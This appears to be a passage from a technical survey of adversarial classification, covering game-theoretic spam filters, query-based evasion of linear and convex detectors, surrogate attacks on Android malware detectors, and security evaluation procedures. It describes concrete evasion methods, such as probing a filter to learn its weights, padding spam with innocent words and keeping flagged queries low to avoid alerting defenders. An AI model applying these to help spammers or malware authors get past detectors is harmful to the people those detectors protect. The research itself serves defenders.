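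### A classifier that expects camouflage

The aware classifier reconsiders how likely a malicious sender is to produce the message x′ that it has received. She may have written x′ herself, or she may have written something else and camouflaged it as x′. If A(x) is what the adversary sends when her original is x, then

P_A(x′ | M) = Σ P(x | M), summed over every x with A(x) = x′

The classifier uses this sum in place of P(x′ | M). The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same.

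If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and a message's exact feature vector has probability 0.001 in legitimate mail and 0.0001 in original spam, the odds that the message is spam are 0.1 and naive Bayes passes it. But if this message is also the easiest disguise for four other spam messages, each with probability 0.002, the aware classifier adds their probabilities to the original 0.0001 and gets 0.0081. The odds rise to 8.1, above the threshold of 5.5, so it blocks the message.

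Checking every possible original would take too long. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if x′ is the minimum-cost camouflage of some original, it is also the minimum-cost camouflage of any version in which the adversary has made only some of the changes. The classifier can therefore start from x′, undo one change at a time and keep only the changes that lead back to a possible original. In the experiments, summing the probabilities of the originals one change away from x′ was enough.

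### The Ling-Spam test

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. The adversary gained 20 for each delivered spam and lost some of that for each change she made. In one scenario she lost 1 for each word she added, so she could add about 20 before the gain was gone. In another she lost 0.1 for each character she added. In the last she could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and lost 1 for each replacement. With a false positive penalty of 10, the errors were as follows.

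| Adversary's changes | Ordinary filter: false negatives | Ordinary filter: false positives | Aware classifier: false negatives | Aware classifier: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding words to the spam made the ordinary filter miss all of it, up from a fifth, without changing the filter's false positives. Against the same attack, the aware classifier missed only a fifth. Replacing words with synonyms hurt the ordinary filter less, probably because most words have few synonyms, but the aware classifier recovered less of the loss and still missed 34% of the spam.

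The aware classifier also made fewer false positives than the ordinary filter. If a message looks like spam but would have been easy to disguise, the classifier labels it legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it.

Dalvi and colleagues also extended the game over repeated rounds. In each round, the adversary trained a new naive Bayes filter on the current classifier's labels and camouflaged her mail against this copy. The classifier then adapted to the new camouflage. When the adversary camouflaged mail by adding words, the game never stabilized, and the classifier's average payoff alternated between two values.

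Suppose the word "syntax" strongly indicates that an email is legitimate. Spammers add it to their mail, so the next filter no longer treats it as a sign of legitimate mail. Spammers then stop using it, and the filter after that treats it as a sign of legitimate mail again. The adversary-aware classifier did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but a designer who retrains on recent mail may still be reopening loopholes from two rounds earlier.

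### Where the argument is weak

Each player knows the other's payoffs and costs, and the adversary also knows the trained filter, including its probabilities. Dalvi and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice but hoped that each side could make a rough guess. A wrong guess can cause false negatives again. In the example with the gap of 5, camouflage costs 3. If evasion gains the adversary 4 but the classifier's designer estimates the gain at 2.5, camouflage appears not to be worth its cost, so the aware classifier leaves the adversary's original message out of the sum and may pass the disguised one.

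Another weakness is that the classifier was tested only against the adversary it was designed for. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, describe the method as the first two steps of an exchange in which the adversary never responds to the robust classifier. Even in the repeated game, the adversary plans against a naive Bayes copy.

The formula implies that a spammer could evade the aware classifier simply by sending messages unaltered. The assumed adversary disguises every message it finds worthwhile to disguise, so if such a message arrives unaltered, the aware classifier gives it a malicious probability of zero and lets it through. In the test with added words, the assumed adversary would have found it worthwhile to disguise all 387 of the spam messages that the ordinary filter had caught. By the formula, a spammer who disguised none of them would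 get all 387 past the aware classifier. Running the ordinary filter alongside it would catch them, but would bring back the two false positives.

The figure of 93 is therefore best read as what a designer can achieve if her model of the adversary is exactly right. The rise from 94 to 481 depends less on the theory, since it requires only an adversary who knows the filter and can add about 20 words.

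### When the adversary sees the detector first

Later models let the adversary respond to the improved detector. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move, and a follower sees it before choosing a response. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) makes the filter's designer the leader, because a spammer can probe a filter before sending a campaign. The designer chooses the weights w that minimise the designer's loss after the spammer's best response to w. If several responses are equally good for the spammer, the designer plans for the one that is worst for the designer.

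The adversary's loss need not be the opposite of the classifier's. A fraudster wants to profit, not to harm the provider as much as possible, so a designer who assumes the most harmful adversary may prepare for the wrong attacks.

Such problems are hard to solve in general, but Brückner and Scheffer found manageable cases. In the simplest, the filter is linear, the sender wants a low score, and a change costs her ρ/2 times its squared length. She minimises

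w · x′ + (ρ/2) ‖x′ − x‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the spammer's best response, x′ = x − w/ρ. This moves the message in the direction opposite to the weight vector and lowers its score by ‖w‖²/ρ. If ‖w‖ is 2 and ρ is 4, the score falls by 1. Doubling every weight doubles the original scores but quadruples the drop, so a designer who expects this response keeps the weights small. The designer also requires a wider safety margin for spam than for legitimate mail.

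Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on real mail from four collections, the longest covering seven years, with no simulated adversary. In each collection, they trained every filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000, then tested it on all later messages in 20 consecutive blocks. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that are spam. Over the 80 blocks, a leader-and-follower filter scored significantly higher than a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, in 69 and significantly lower in 6. Against a filter based on a version of the game with directly opposed losses, the counts were 48 and 9.

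This is better evidence than a simulation of the assumed adversary, but it does not separate the effect of the game from other causes. The spammers were reacting to the filters in use at the time and never saw the ones being tested. Mail also changes for reasons unrelated to filters, and a model with small weights may cope better with old training data. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and most methods performed similarly on a collection spanning only about three months.

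The mathematics also allows any change to any feature. Li and Vorobeychik point out that this does not fit the yes-or-no features typical of spam filters.

### When both sides move at once

If the adversary cannot inspect the detector, a game with simultaneous moves may fit better. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, looked for conditions under which such a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Uniqueness matters because if the players follow different equilibria, both may do arbitrarily badly. Brückner and Scheffer had published a uniqueness theorem in 2009, but Kanzow found a flaw in its proof, and the 2012 paper replaces it.

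For a filter based on logistic regression, with all messages weighted equally, one equilibrium is guaranteed if

ρ_designer × ρ_sender ≥ 1

Here ρ_designer is the penalty on large weights and ρ_sender is the penalty on changing a message. When their product was between 1/4 and 1, repeated searches still found the same solution. At 1/8 or 1/16, some searches failed or moved toward different equilibria.

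Brückner and colleagues then measured how much performance a filter loses by preparing for an adversary who does not appear. They compared the equilibrium filter with ordinary logistic regression on unaltered mail and on mail altered as the equilibrium predicts. These are the F-measures for two of the four collections.

| Collection | Filter | Unaltered mail | Altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | Ordinary | 0.957 | 0.912 |
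| Email provider | Equilibrium | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | Ordinary | 0.987 | 0.958 |
| Mailing lists | Equilibrium | 0.984 | 0.976 |

At the email provider, preparing for the adversary loses 0.033 when she does not attack and gains 0.013 when she does. Preparing therefore gives a net gain on a simple average only if she attacks more than about 70% of the time. On the mailing lists, the threshold is about 14%.

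Brückner and Scheffer had already warned that a Nash strategy is safe for the defender only if the adversary also plays a Nash strategy, the equilibrium is unique and the adversary has no information about the filter. The last condition fails when a spammer can use a test account to see which messages get through.

### Thresholds chosen at random

An adversary who knows a fixed threshold can stay just below it. If the defender lowers it, the adversary moves down again, and the defender flags more and more normal users. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, show that the solution is usually to draw the threshold at random.

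Dritsoula and colleagues model detection as a game in which a user is an attacker with probability p. An attacker chooses an attack with reward r and loses c_d if the defender detects her, but she keeps the reward either way. The defender gains c_d from a detection and loses c_fa for flagging a normal user. They prove that the defender needs only thresholds on r, regardless of how many features the defender measures.

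The probabilities follow from making each player indifferent. Order the possible rewards r₁, r₂ and so on. An attacker who moves up from rᵢ₋₁ to rᵢ gains the difference, so the chance of detection must rise by just enough to cancel it. The defender must therefore choose the threshold rᵢ with probability

βᵢ = (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / c_d

The defender, in turn, is indifferent about flagging users at rᵢ only if the detections there are worth as much as the false alarms cost. If P_N(rᵢ) is the share of normal users at that level, an attacker must choose it with probability

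αᵢ = [(1 − p) / p] × (c_fa / c_d) × P_N(rᵢ)

The attacker thus copies normal users' behaviour, but only the most rewarding part of it. The formulas hold inside the range of rewards she uses, and the probabilities at the ends of the range make each distribution sum to 1.

In a numerical example from the paper, users can access a target up to 100 times, and each access is worth 1 to an attacker. Normal users' access counts follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 20. One user in five is an attacker, who loses 120 if detected, and the defender loses 140 for each false alarm. By the formulas, attackers make at least 23 accesses. The defender uses each threshold from 24 to 100 with probability 1/120, and flags nobody the remaining 36% of the time. An attacker who makes 40 accesses is caught with probability 17/120, so her expected payoff is 40 − 17 = 23, the same as she would get from 23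 accesses with no risk of detection.

In this equilibrium the defender catches only about 2% of attackers, so the false negative rate is 98%. The detector still reduces attackers' accesses from 100 each to an average of between 25 and 26. A fixed threshold of 24 would also hold an attacker's payoff to 23, but it would flag 19% of normal users, while the random threshold flags less than 0.5%. When adversaries adapt, much of a detector's value can come from deterring attacks, which the false negative rate does not measure.

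Unlike the aware classifier of 2004, the defender's strategy also guarantees her an expected payoff at least as good as at the equilibrium, even if the attacker departs from his equilibrium strategy. She still has to know the rewards and costs, which the model assumes are common knowledge.

The results also depend on the attacker keeping her reward after detection. Dritsoula and colleagues say that this assumption fits malicious apps, which earn money before the store removes them, but not spam, which earns nothing if the filter blocks it.

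### When the adversary's payoffs are unknown

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, reject common knowledge as unrealistic in security. Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, takes the side of the designer alone. She describes her uncertainty about the adversary's gains, costs and beliefs with probability distributions, draws many possible adversaries from them and works out what each would do. The share of draws in which the adversary turns x into x′ estimates the probability p(x → x′). The classifier then uses

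P_A(x′ | M) = Σ p(x → x′) P(x | M)

With common knowledge, every p(x → x′) would be 0 or 1, as in Dalvi and colleagues' model. In the earlier example, four possible originals brought the odds to 8.1. If the designer thinks each original had only a 50% chance of becoming the observed message, the odds fall to about 4, and the filter lets the message through.

The hardest part is guessing what the adversary believes about the classifier, because that depends on what she thinks the classifier assumes about her, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress after a step or two and use a rule of thumb or a deliberately vague distribution for the remaining beliefs.

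They tested the method on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 messages, 1,813 of them spam, described by the presence or absence of 54 words. The adversary could add one word. The new classifier kept its accuracy above 90% and missed less spam than naive Bayes did on the attacked mail. As the designer's uncertainty about the adversary's beliefs grew, false positives and false negatives both became more common.

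In this test the adversary's true gains and costs were the averages of the designer's distributions, so the designer was uncertain but right on average. Like the aware classifier, this classifier also had fewer false positives than naive Bayes, because it assumes that spammers rarely send spam unaltered. A spammer who does send unaltered spam could again benefit.

The calculation grows quickly with the number of words the adversary can add. A message that contains 30 of the listed words has 31 possible originals if she can add at most one word, but 174,437 if she can add up to five.

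### Substitutes, and why fewer features can help the adversary

All these models require a cost for each change the adversary makes, and the obvious choices can be far too high. A common one adds a cost for every feature that differs from her ideal message, so replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes, although the meaning is the same. Li and Vorobeychik call such swaps feature cross-substitution. Their paper, *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, groups features that can replace one another, such as synonyms or misspellings, into classes and assigns a lower cost to swaps within a class. On mail from the Enron corpus, a standard collection of company email, this greatly lowered the cost of evasion, and larger classes lowered it further.

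The same problem occurs outside spam. On a Unix system, "cp file1 file2" copies a file, and so does "cat file1 > file2". A detector that has learned to recognise only one of these commands in malicious scripts will miss the other.

Substitution undermines feature selection, a routine step in building detectors. Designers usually discard features that do little to separate the classes, because a model with too many features fits chance patterns in its training data. If spammers have mostly written "money", a spam filter's designers may keep that word and drop "cash" as uninformative. A spammer can then switch to "cash", which the filter no longer measures.

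Li and Vorobeychik tested this with four types of classifier, using between 5 and 1,000 features of the Enron mail. Without an adversary, the error typically stopped falling at a moderate number of features. The best number tended to be higher when they simulated an adversary, and evasion could then account for most of the remaining error. Designers who choose the number of features by cross-validation will therefore tend to choose too few.

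One remedy is to give the filter a single feature for each class of substitutes, such as "contains money, cash or a similar word". This often did much better than the filters of Brückner and Scheffer on the Enron mail, but relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. The other remedy is a leader-and-follower game with many adversaries. Each malicious message in the training data represents an adversary who would prefer to send exactly that message and has a limited budget for changes and queries. The designer chooses the weights anticipating all their responses. To keep the problem solvable, Li and Vorobeychik merged the adversaries into about 100 groups.

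The resulting filter had the lowest error in all the comparisons they reported, and it used more features as the adversary's query budget grew. But the test adversary used the same kind of search that the filter's designers had assumed, which gave their filter an advantage over those built for a different opponent. Their 2018 paper adds tests in which the adversary differs from the one assumed, and reports that the approach remains effective. Retraining on simulated attacks was already a common defence for neural networks, and the paper also develops a systematic version of it with a theoretical guarantee.

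### Where the costs come from

Dalvi and colleagues simply chose a gain of 20 for each delivered spam and a penalty of 1 for each added word. Brückner and colleagues tried to use data to estimate the sender's penalty for changing a message. They trained filters on old mail and looked for the penalty that worked best on somewhat newer mail. The choice made almost no difference on that mail but did matter on later mail, so they concluded that the penalty is hard to estimate without labelled examples of the future attack.

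Li and Vorobeychik use each adversary's past messages to infer what she would prefer to send if there were no filter. This inference is wrong if she had already disguised those messages to get past an earlier filter, because the model then treats the disguised messages as the ones she prefers and overstates how much she would lose by changing them further.

Sales figures would be a more direct source. Suppose a spam message draws 15 responses per million deliveries, Graham's upper estimate, and a reworded version draws 12. The rewording costs the spammer a fifth of her sales per delivery, so it pays if deliveries rise by more than 25%. If the filter passes 10% of the original messages and 50% of the reworded ones, her sales quadruple. But only she is likely to have such figures, and they will differ from one product to the next.

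If the costs are known, a game model can identify which changes are worth making, show why adversaries aim just below a fixed threshold, and predict how each side will respond to the other. But the model cannot supply the costs, and the predicted false negatives can depend entirely on them. In the example with the gap of 5, the classifier catches every copy of the message if evasion is worth 2.5 to the adversary and misses every copy if it is worth 3.5.

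## Theory: how many queries an adversary needs

Most of the game models assume the adversary knows the detector or can predict how it was trained. A real spammer or malware writer rarely knows that much, but she can often send inputs to the detector and see which ones it blocks. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many of these queries she needs to find an evasion nearly as good as the one she would choose with full knowledge.

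### The reverse-engineering problem

The adversary starts with one input that the detector labels malicious and one that it labels legitimate. She also has a base input xᵃ, the version she would most like to use, such as the email with the best sales pitch. Using some other input x costs her

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among all inputs that the detector labels legitimate. Dalvi and colleagues' minimum cost camouflage has this cost too, but here the adversary must look for it without seeing the weights.

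Lowd and Meek count a family of detectors as easy to evade if an adversary can always get within a fixed factor of the minimal cost using polynomially many queries. Roughly, doubling the number of features then multiplies the number of queries by a constant, such as 4 or 8, whereas with exponential growth each added feature multiplies it.

The adversary needs only one input that passes with little sacrifice on her part, so she does not have to learn the detector's whole decision boundary. Learning theory, by contrast, usually judges a copy of a detector by how often it agrees with the original on typical inputs.

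Some detectors are still hard to evade. Suppose a detector with 30 yes-or-no features passes only two of the roughly one billion possible inputs, and the adversary has been given the one less useful to her. Unless she is lucky, she must try nearly every input to find the better one. Such a detector would also block almost all legitimate inputs, so it is more useful to study realistic detectors.

### Linear detectors with continuous features

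For linear detectors whose features can take any value, Lowd and Meek gave a three-step method that gets as close to the minimal cost as the adversary likes.

1. She takes the malicious input and changes its features, one at a time, to the values in the legitimate input. At some point the label flips, so the feature she has just changed must have a weight other than zero.
2. She adjusts that feature by binary search until the input lies almost exactly on the boundary, then moves it one unit to the legitimate side. She now has an input at a known distance from the boundary.
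3. Starting from there, she changes each of the other features in turn until the label flips. The smaller the change she needs, the larger the feature's weight.

Once the adversary knows the weights, she needs to change only one feature of xᵃ, the one with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost. Suppose the score must fall by 10 and three features have weights of 2, 3 and 1 and unit costs of 1, 3 and 0.2. Changing only the first feature costs 5, and changing only the second costs 10. The third must change by 10 units, but that costs only 2. Any combination of features would cost more than 2.

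The searches are short because each query halves the remaining uncertainty. If each search takes 20 queries, a detector with 1,000 features takes about 20,000. But the method assumes that the adversary can change a single feature as much as she needs to, which is impossible with yes-or-no features.

### Linear detectors with yes-or-no features

When features are yes-or-no, it can be hard to find out whether a given feature ever affects the detector's decision. Suppose four features have weights of 3, 5, 6 and 14, a fifth has a weight of 0.5, and the detector blocks any input that scores above 20. An input with only the features weighted 6 and 14 scores exactly 20 and passes, but adding the fifth feature gets it blocked. If the threshold were 18 instead, the fifth feature would never change a label, because no combination of the other four adds up to exactly 18. Checking for such a combination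 is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently.

The adversary can avoid this problem. Lowd and Meek proved that if every change costs the same, she can always find an evasion that costs at most twice the minimum. She starts from the legitimate message, which differs from her ideal message in many places, and repeats two steps for as long as the result still passes:

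- undo any single change that turns out to be unnecessary
- replace any two changes with one new change

Suppose the score must fall by 10, and the legitimate message differs from the adversary's ideal one by five changes that each lower the score by 2.4. She can't undo any of them, because the remaining four would lower the score by only 9.6. But if some other change lowers the score by 5, she can replace two of the five with it. A second change worth 5 can replace two more, after which she can undo the last of the original changes. She is left with two changes that together lower the score by 10.

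The proof generalises this example. Suppose the best solution makes m changes and the adversary is stuck with more than 2m. She can't undo any of her changes, so without one of them, the rest fall short of the required reduction. The rest contain at least m separate pairs, so the weakest pair contributes less than 1/m of that reduction. The best solution achieves the reduction with m changes, so at least one of them contributes 1/m or more. She could replace her weakest pair with that change, which contradicts the assumption that she was stuck. The full proof also deals with changes that the two solutions share.

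### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear spam filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy (a form of logistic regression). They trained both on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and set each to block 10% of legitimate mail. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could change only words on a list. One list had 23,000 dictionary words, another had the 1,000 most common words in the training mail, and a third had 1,000 random words. Each word added or disguised counted as one change. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

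| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Common | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Random | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Common | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
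| Maximum entropy | Random | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median number of changed words was within 17% of the minimum in every setting, and no completed run exceeded the minimum by more than 50%, although the theorem allows up to 100%. With the shorter lists, the attack needed far fewer queries and only a few more changed words.

These figures exclude the runs that could not start, which were 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs. In those runs, swapping words in the body never flipped the label because other features, such as those from the headers, decided it. Lowd and Meek thought that a spammer could usually avoid this by changing the subject line or starting from another pair of messages, but they did not test it.

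Even the smallest median, 9,000 queries, is a lot of test messages for one piece of spam. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries, so these counts are sufficient, but a spammer who knows more about filters may need far fewer.

### Detectors with curved boundaries

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the theory in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* to detectors where either the malicious or the legitimate inputs form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Examples include linear detectors and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere around normal behaviour.

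Suppose the malicious region is convex and costs add up across features as before. The inputs that cost C or less then form a diamond around xᵃ. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, each of which differs from xᵃ in a single feature. If the detector labels every corner malicious, convexity makes the whole diamond malicious, so evasion must cost more than C. If it labels any corner benign, the adversary has an evasion that costs C. She can therefore find the minimal cost by binary search on C.

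For example, suppose a detector has 1,000 features and the adversary knows the minimal cost lies between 1 and 1,024. She can get within 10% of it in seven rounds of at most 2,000 queries each, or 14,000 in all. Nelson and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee this accuracy with fewer than 1,000 queries. The search doesn't map the boundary, which could take exponentially many queries for a general convex region.

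When the legitimate region is the convex one, the evasion requiring the smallest change need not be at a corner, and the method of Nelson and colleagues needs on the order of D⁵ queries for D features. That is polynomial, but with 1,000 features it is about 10¹⁵ queries, far more than any real adversary could make.

The number of queries also depends on how the adversary measures cost. If the malicious region is convex and cost is the Euclidean length of the change, finding an evasion within twice the minimum cost takes at least (4/3)^((D − 2)/2) queries in the worst case, where D is the number of features. That is about 1.3 million queries for 100 features and more than 10⁶² for 1,000. This worst case is over all detectors with a convex malicious region, so an adversary who knows that the detector is linear can avoid the bound by learning the weights and calculating the shortest change.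 An adversary who accepts a higher cost can search only the 2 × D directions that raise or lower a single feature, which gets her within √D times the minimum, or 10 times with 100 features.

*Query complexity of adversarial attacks*, a later theoretical paper, gives another condition under which every adversary needs many queries. The condition is that the detector makes few errors, but small changes to an input can reach them. The locations of these errors must also depend so much on the random training sample that no particular input is likely to be misclassified. Each yes-or-no answer from the detector gives the adversary at most one bit of information about where the errors are.

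### Replacing queries with a surrogate

An adversary who already knows something about the detector can use fewer queries. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) compares three ways of finding innocent words to add to spam. In the first, which needs no queries, the spammer ranks words by how much more often they occur in public English text, such as news articles, than in a public archive of spam. Naive Bayes sets its weights by a similar comparison, so the ranking is a crude surrogate for the filter. In the other two, the spammer adds dictionary words to a message that the filter only just blocks, and keeps either the first words that get it through or, after further queries, the best ones. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through.

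| Source of the words | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best words found | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The figures for attacks without queries somewhat overstate how well those attacks work, because they come from whichever collection of text worked best against each filter. Words from Reuters news were the best choice against naive Bayes, but the spammer would have needed 735 of them against the maximum entropy filter. Without feedback, she could not know which collection to use. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, and Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports the same result from 2004.

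A spammer can reuse a word list across a whole campaign, unlike a single message found to evade the filter. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

An adversary can also train a surrogate model on the detector's decisions. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a designer can learn a type of detector efficiently, an adversary who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently learn a copy. The adversary's task is easier in one way, because the designer's type of model fits the detector's labels exactly but may not fit the true classes perfectly. However, the theorem only guarantees that the copy agrees with the detector on typical inputs, and an evasive input may be far from typical.

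Recent work combines surrogates with a small number of queries. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked seven types of Android malware detector with at most 20 queries per malicious app, and the detector returned only a label. The attacker inserts pieces of code taken from harmless apps. A program learns by trial and error which piece to add next and when to query, using a surrogate trained on separate data. It then applies the same policy to new malware and the real target.

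McFadden and colleagues tested 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target, which could differ in algorithm, features or year of training data. In the matched pairings, only the training samples differed. The researchers used only malware that all the detectors caught before the attack.

| Attack | Matched: success | Matched: average queries | All pairings: success | All pairings: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
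| Learned policy | 96.6% | 3.6 | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Best earlier Android attack | 77.7% | 6.5 | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| Random choices | 62.6% | 10.0 | 59.4% | 10.4 |

Much of the danger comes from being able to add harmless code and try again, since random choices succeeded 59% of the time. Knowledge mattered more against the hardest target, where, with a matched surrogate, the learned policy succeeded 90% of the time and random choices 17%. Letting the policy adapt each app to a new target also worked much more often than reusing apps that had already fooled the surrogate.

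McFadden and colleagues' attacker needs fewer queries than the thousands used in the Hotmail experiment, partly because the goals differ. Lowd and Meek's spammer wanted to make nearly the fewest possible changes, while McFadden and colleagues' attacker stops at the first version that passes. Until then, the detector labels every version "malicious", which tells her little about how it works, so most of what she knows must come from the surrogate.

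### What queries cost

A detector's operator can make queries expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a blocked query is much riskier than one that passes, because it can lead to a suspended account or a blacklisted address. They write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where c₀ is the small basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger cost of one that the detector flags. In their tests of existing attacks on an image classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries were of the flagged kind.

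An adversary can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. Suppose she wants to locate the boundary between a passing image and a blocked one to within one part in 10,000. Binary search takes about 14 queries, and the detector flags about half of them. If she instead moves from the passing image in tiny steps, she may need 10,000 queries, but the detector flags only the last. With 100 coarse steps followed by 100 fine ones, she needs at most about 200 queries, and the detector flags two. Applying this idea to a commercial detector of sexual images cut the median number of flagged queries from 172 to 79.

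That may still be too many queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert defenders, who can rate-limit or block the sender, or have a person review the case. Some defences also watch for series of similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports one that detects attacks on image classifiers within 20 to 45 queries on average.

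Unflagged queries also use up accounts. In an example from *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), a stealthy attack makes 100 flagged queries, which use up 10 accounts, and a million unflagged queries, which use up about 400. At those rates, a flagged query uses up about 250 times as many accounts as an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues judged that some of their stealthiest attacks are worthwhile only when the ratio is around 1,000.

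How tight a query cap must be depends on the attack. A spammer limited to 200 test messages could not complete a typical run of the Hotmail experiment, but a cap of 20 would still allow McFadden and colleagues' attack. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) describes an attack that falls between these two. Against one detector of malicious network traffic, it reached 36% of its final success rate with 200 probes, 70% with 500 and 89% with 1,000. According to the paper, this volume is too low to trigger an alarm in mainstream intrusion detection products. Computing time can also limit an attack. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), an attack on Windows malware detectors used up to 240 search steps per file, and its running time made much larger searches impractical.

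### Hidden, noisy and outdated answers

Nelson and colleagues list other obstacles. The adversary may see only some of the detector's answers, may not know all the features, and must send real emails or programs rather than arbitrary feature vectors. She can use a test account to learn how a provider's shared filter treats a message, but this tells her little about a personal filter like Graham's.

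The adversary can send many queries at once, so delayed answers slow her down once per batch rather than once per query. In the example with 1,000 features, she could send the 14,000 queries in seven batches. If the answers to each batch took a day, the search would take a week, which is a problem for her only if the detector changes in the meantime.

Adding random errors to a filter's answers is a weak defence on its own. If the filter gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently for each query, the majority of five answers about the same message is wrong less than 1% of the time. The adversary can therefore overcome the noise with about five times as many queries, while the filter's users get extra errors across all their mail. Lowd and Meek also considered adding noise only near the boundary, but noticed that the adversary could infer from the inconsistent answers that she was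 close to it.

Switching at random between two detectors limits how well an adversary can copy them. If the detectors disagree on 10% of inputs and the operator uses each half the time, Vorobeychik and Li's theorem implies that even her best copy is wrong 5% of the time. But the detectors become more alike as the operator gets more training data, and in tests on the Enron mail the benefit faded.

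Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. In a preliminary test, adding words from their lists to spam cut the amount blocked by between 63% and 99.9%, depending on the filter and the list. After retraining on examples of the attack, the filters blocked about as much spam as before, even when it contained the added words. The spammer in this test kept using the old list. A real spammer could search for a new one, using a few thousand queries each time, so retraining helps only if it is faster than her search.

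An adversary with a surrogate has less to relearn. In half of McFadden and colleagues' pairings, the surrogate and the target were trained on different years of data, yet the average success rate across all pairings was 78.8%.

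## Experiments that change feature vectors

Theory can show what an adversary gains against a given kind of detector, but how much a particular spam filter's detection rate would fall depends on the weights it has learned. A tester can measure the drop by simulating attacks. The quickest way is to edit the feature vectors of malicious inputs without changing the inputs. For example, to simulate a spammer who adds the word "syntax" to a message, the tester changes a single 0 to a 1 in the message's feature vector.

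Before 2014, researchers who tested detectors by changing feature vectors usually designed each test for one application and one attack. That year, Biggio and colleagues set out a procedure that works for any detector, and tried it on spam filtering, biometric login and network intrusion detection.

### The evaluation procedure

The procedure has four steps:

1. State an adversary model, and work out the best strategy for an adversary with that goal, knowledge and capability.
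2. Describe how her strategy alters the distribution of the data.
3. Build a test set that follows the altered distribution.
4. Measure the detector's performance on this test set, then repeat the measurement for stronger attacks.

The second step allows for an adversary who changes only some of the malicious inputs. If A is the event that she has changed an input, then

p_use(X | M) = p(A | M) × p(X | M, A) + p(not A | M) × p(X | M, not A)

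The stationarity assumption now covers only the unchanged inputs, for which p(X | M, not A) = p_design(X | M).

The false negative rate is an average of the miss rates on changed and unchanged malicious inputs, weighted by the share of each. If a detector misses 5% of unchanged malicious inputs and 80% of changed ones, and the adversary changes 30% of all malicious inputs, the detector misses 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 80%, or 27.5%. In most experiments on evasion, the adversary is assumed to change every malicious input, so the reported rate would be 80%.

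Nobody can write down the distribution of changed inputs for a real campaign, so the tester uses a collection of simulated inputs. To produce each test input, the tester first draws a class, then draws whether the adversary has changed the input, and finally picks a vector from the collection that matches both draws. The same routine can produce a poisoned training set.

The fourth step produces the security evaluation curve, which plots performance against the amount of change the adversary is allowed to make. At zero change, the curve shows the result of an ordinary test. Biggio and Roli point out that the detector that performs best on the ordinary test may also have the curve that falls fastest.

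### Eight spam filters that look alike

For the spam example, Biggio and colleagues took the first 20,000 emails by date from TREC 2007, a public collection of about 75,000. They trained filters on the first 10,000 and tested them on the next 10,000. They compared two linear methods, a support vector machine and logistic regression, each with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words, for a total of eight filters.

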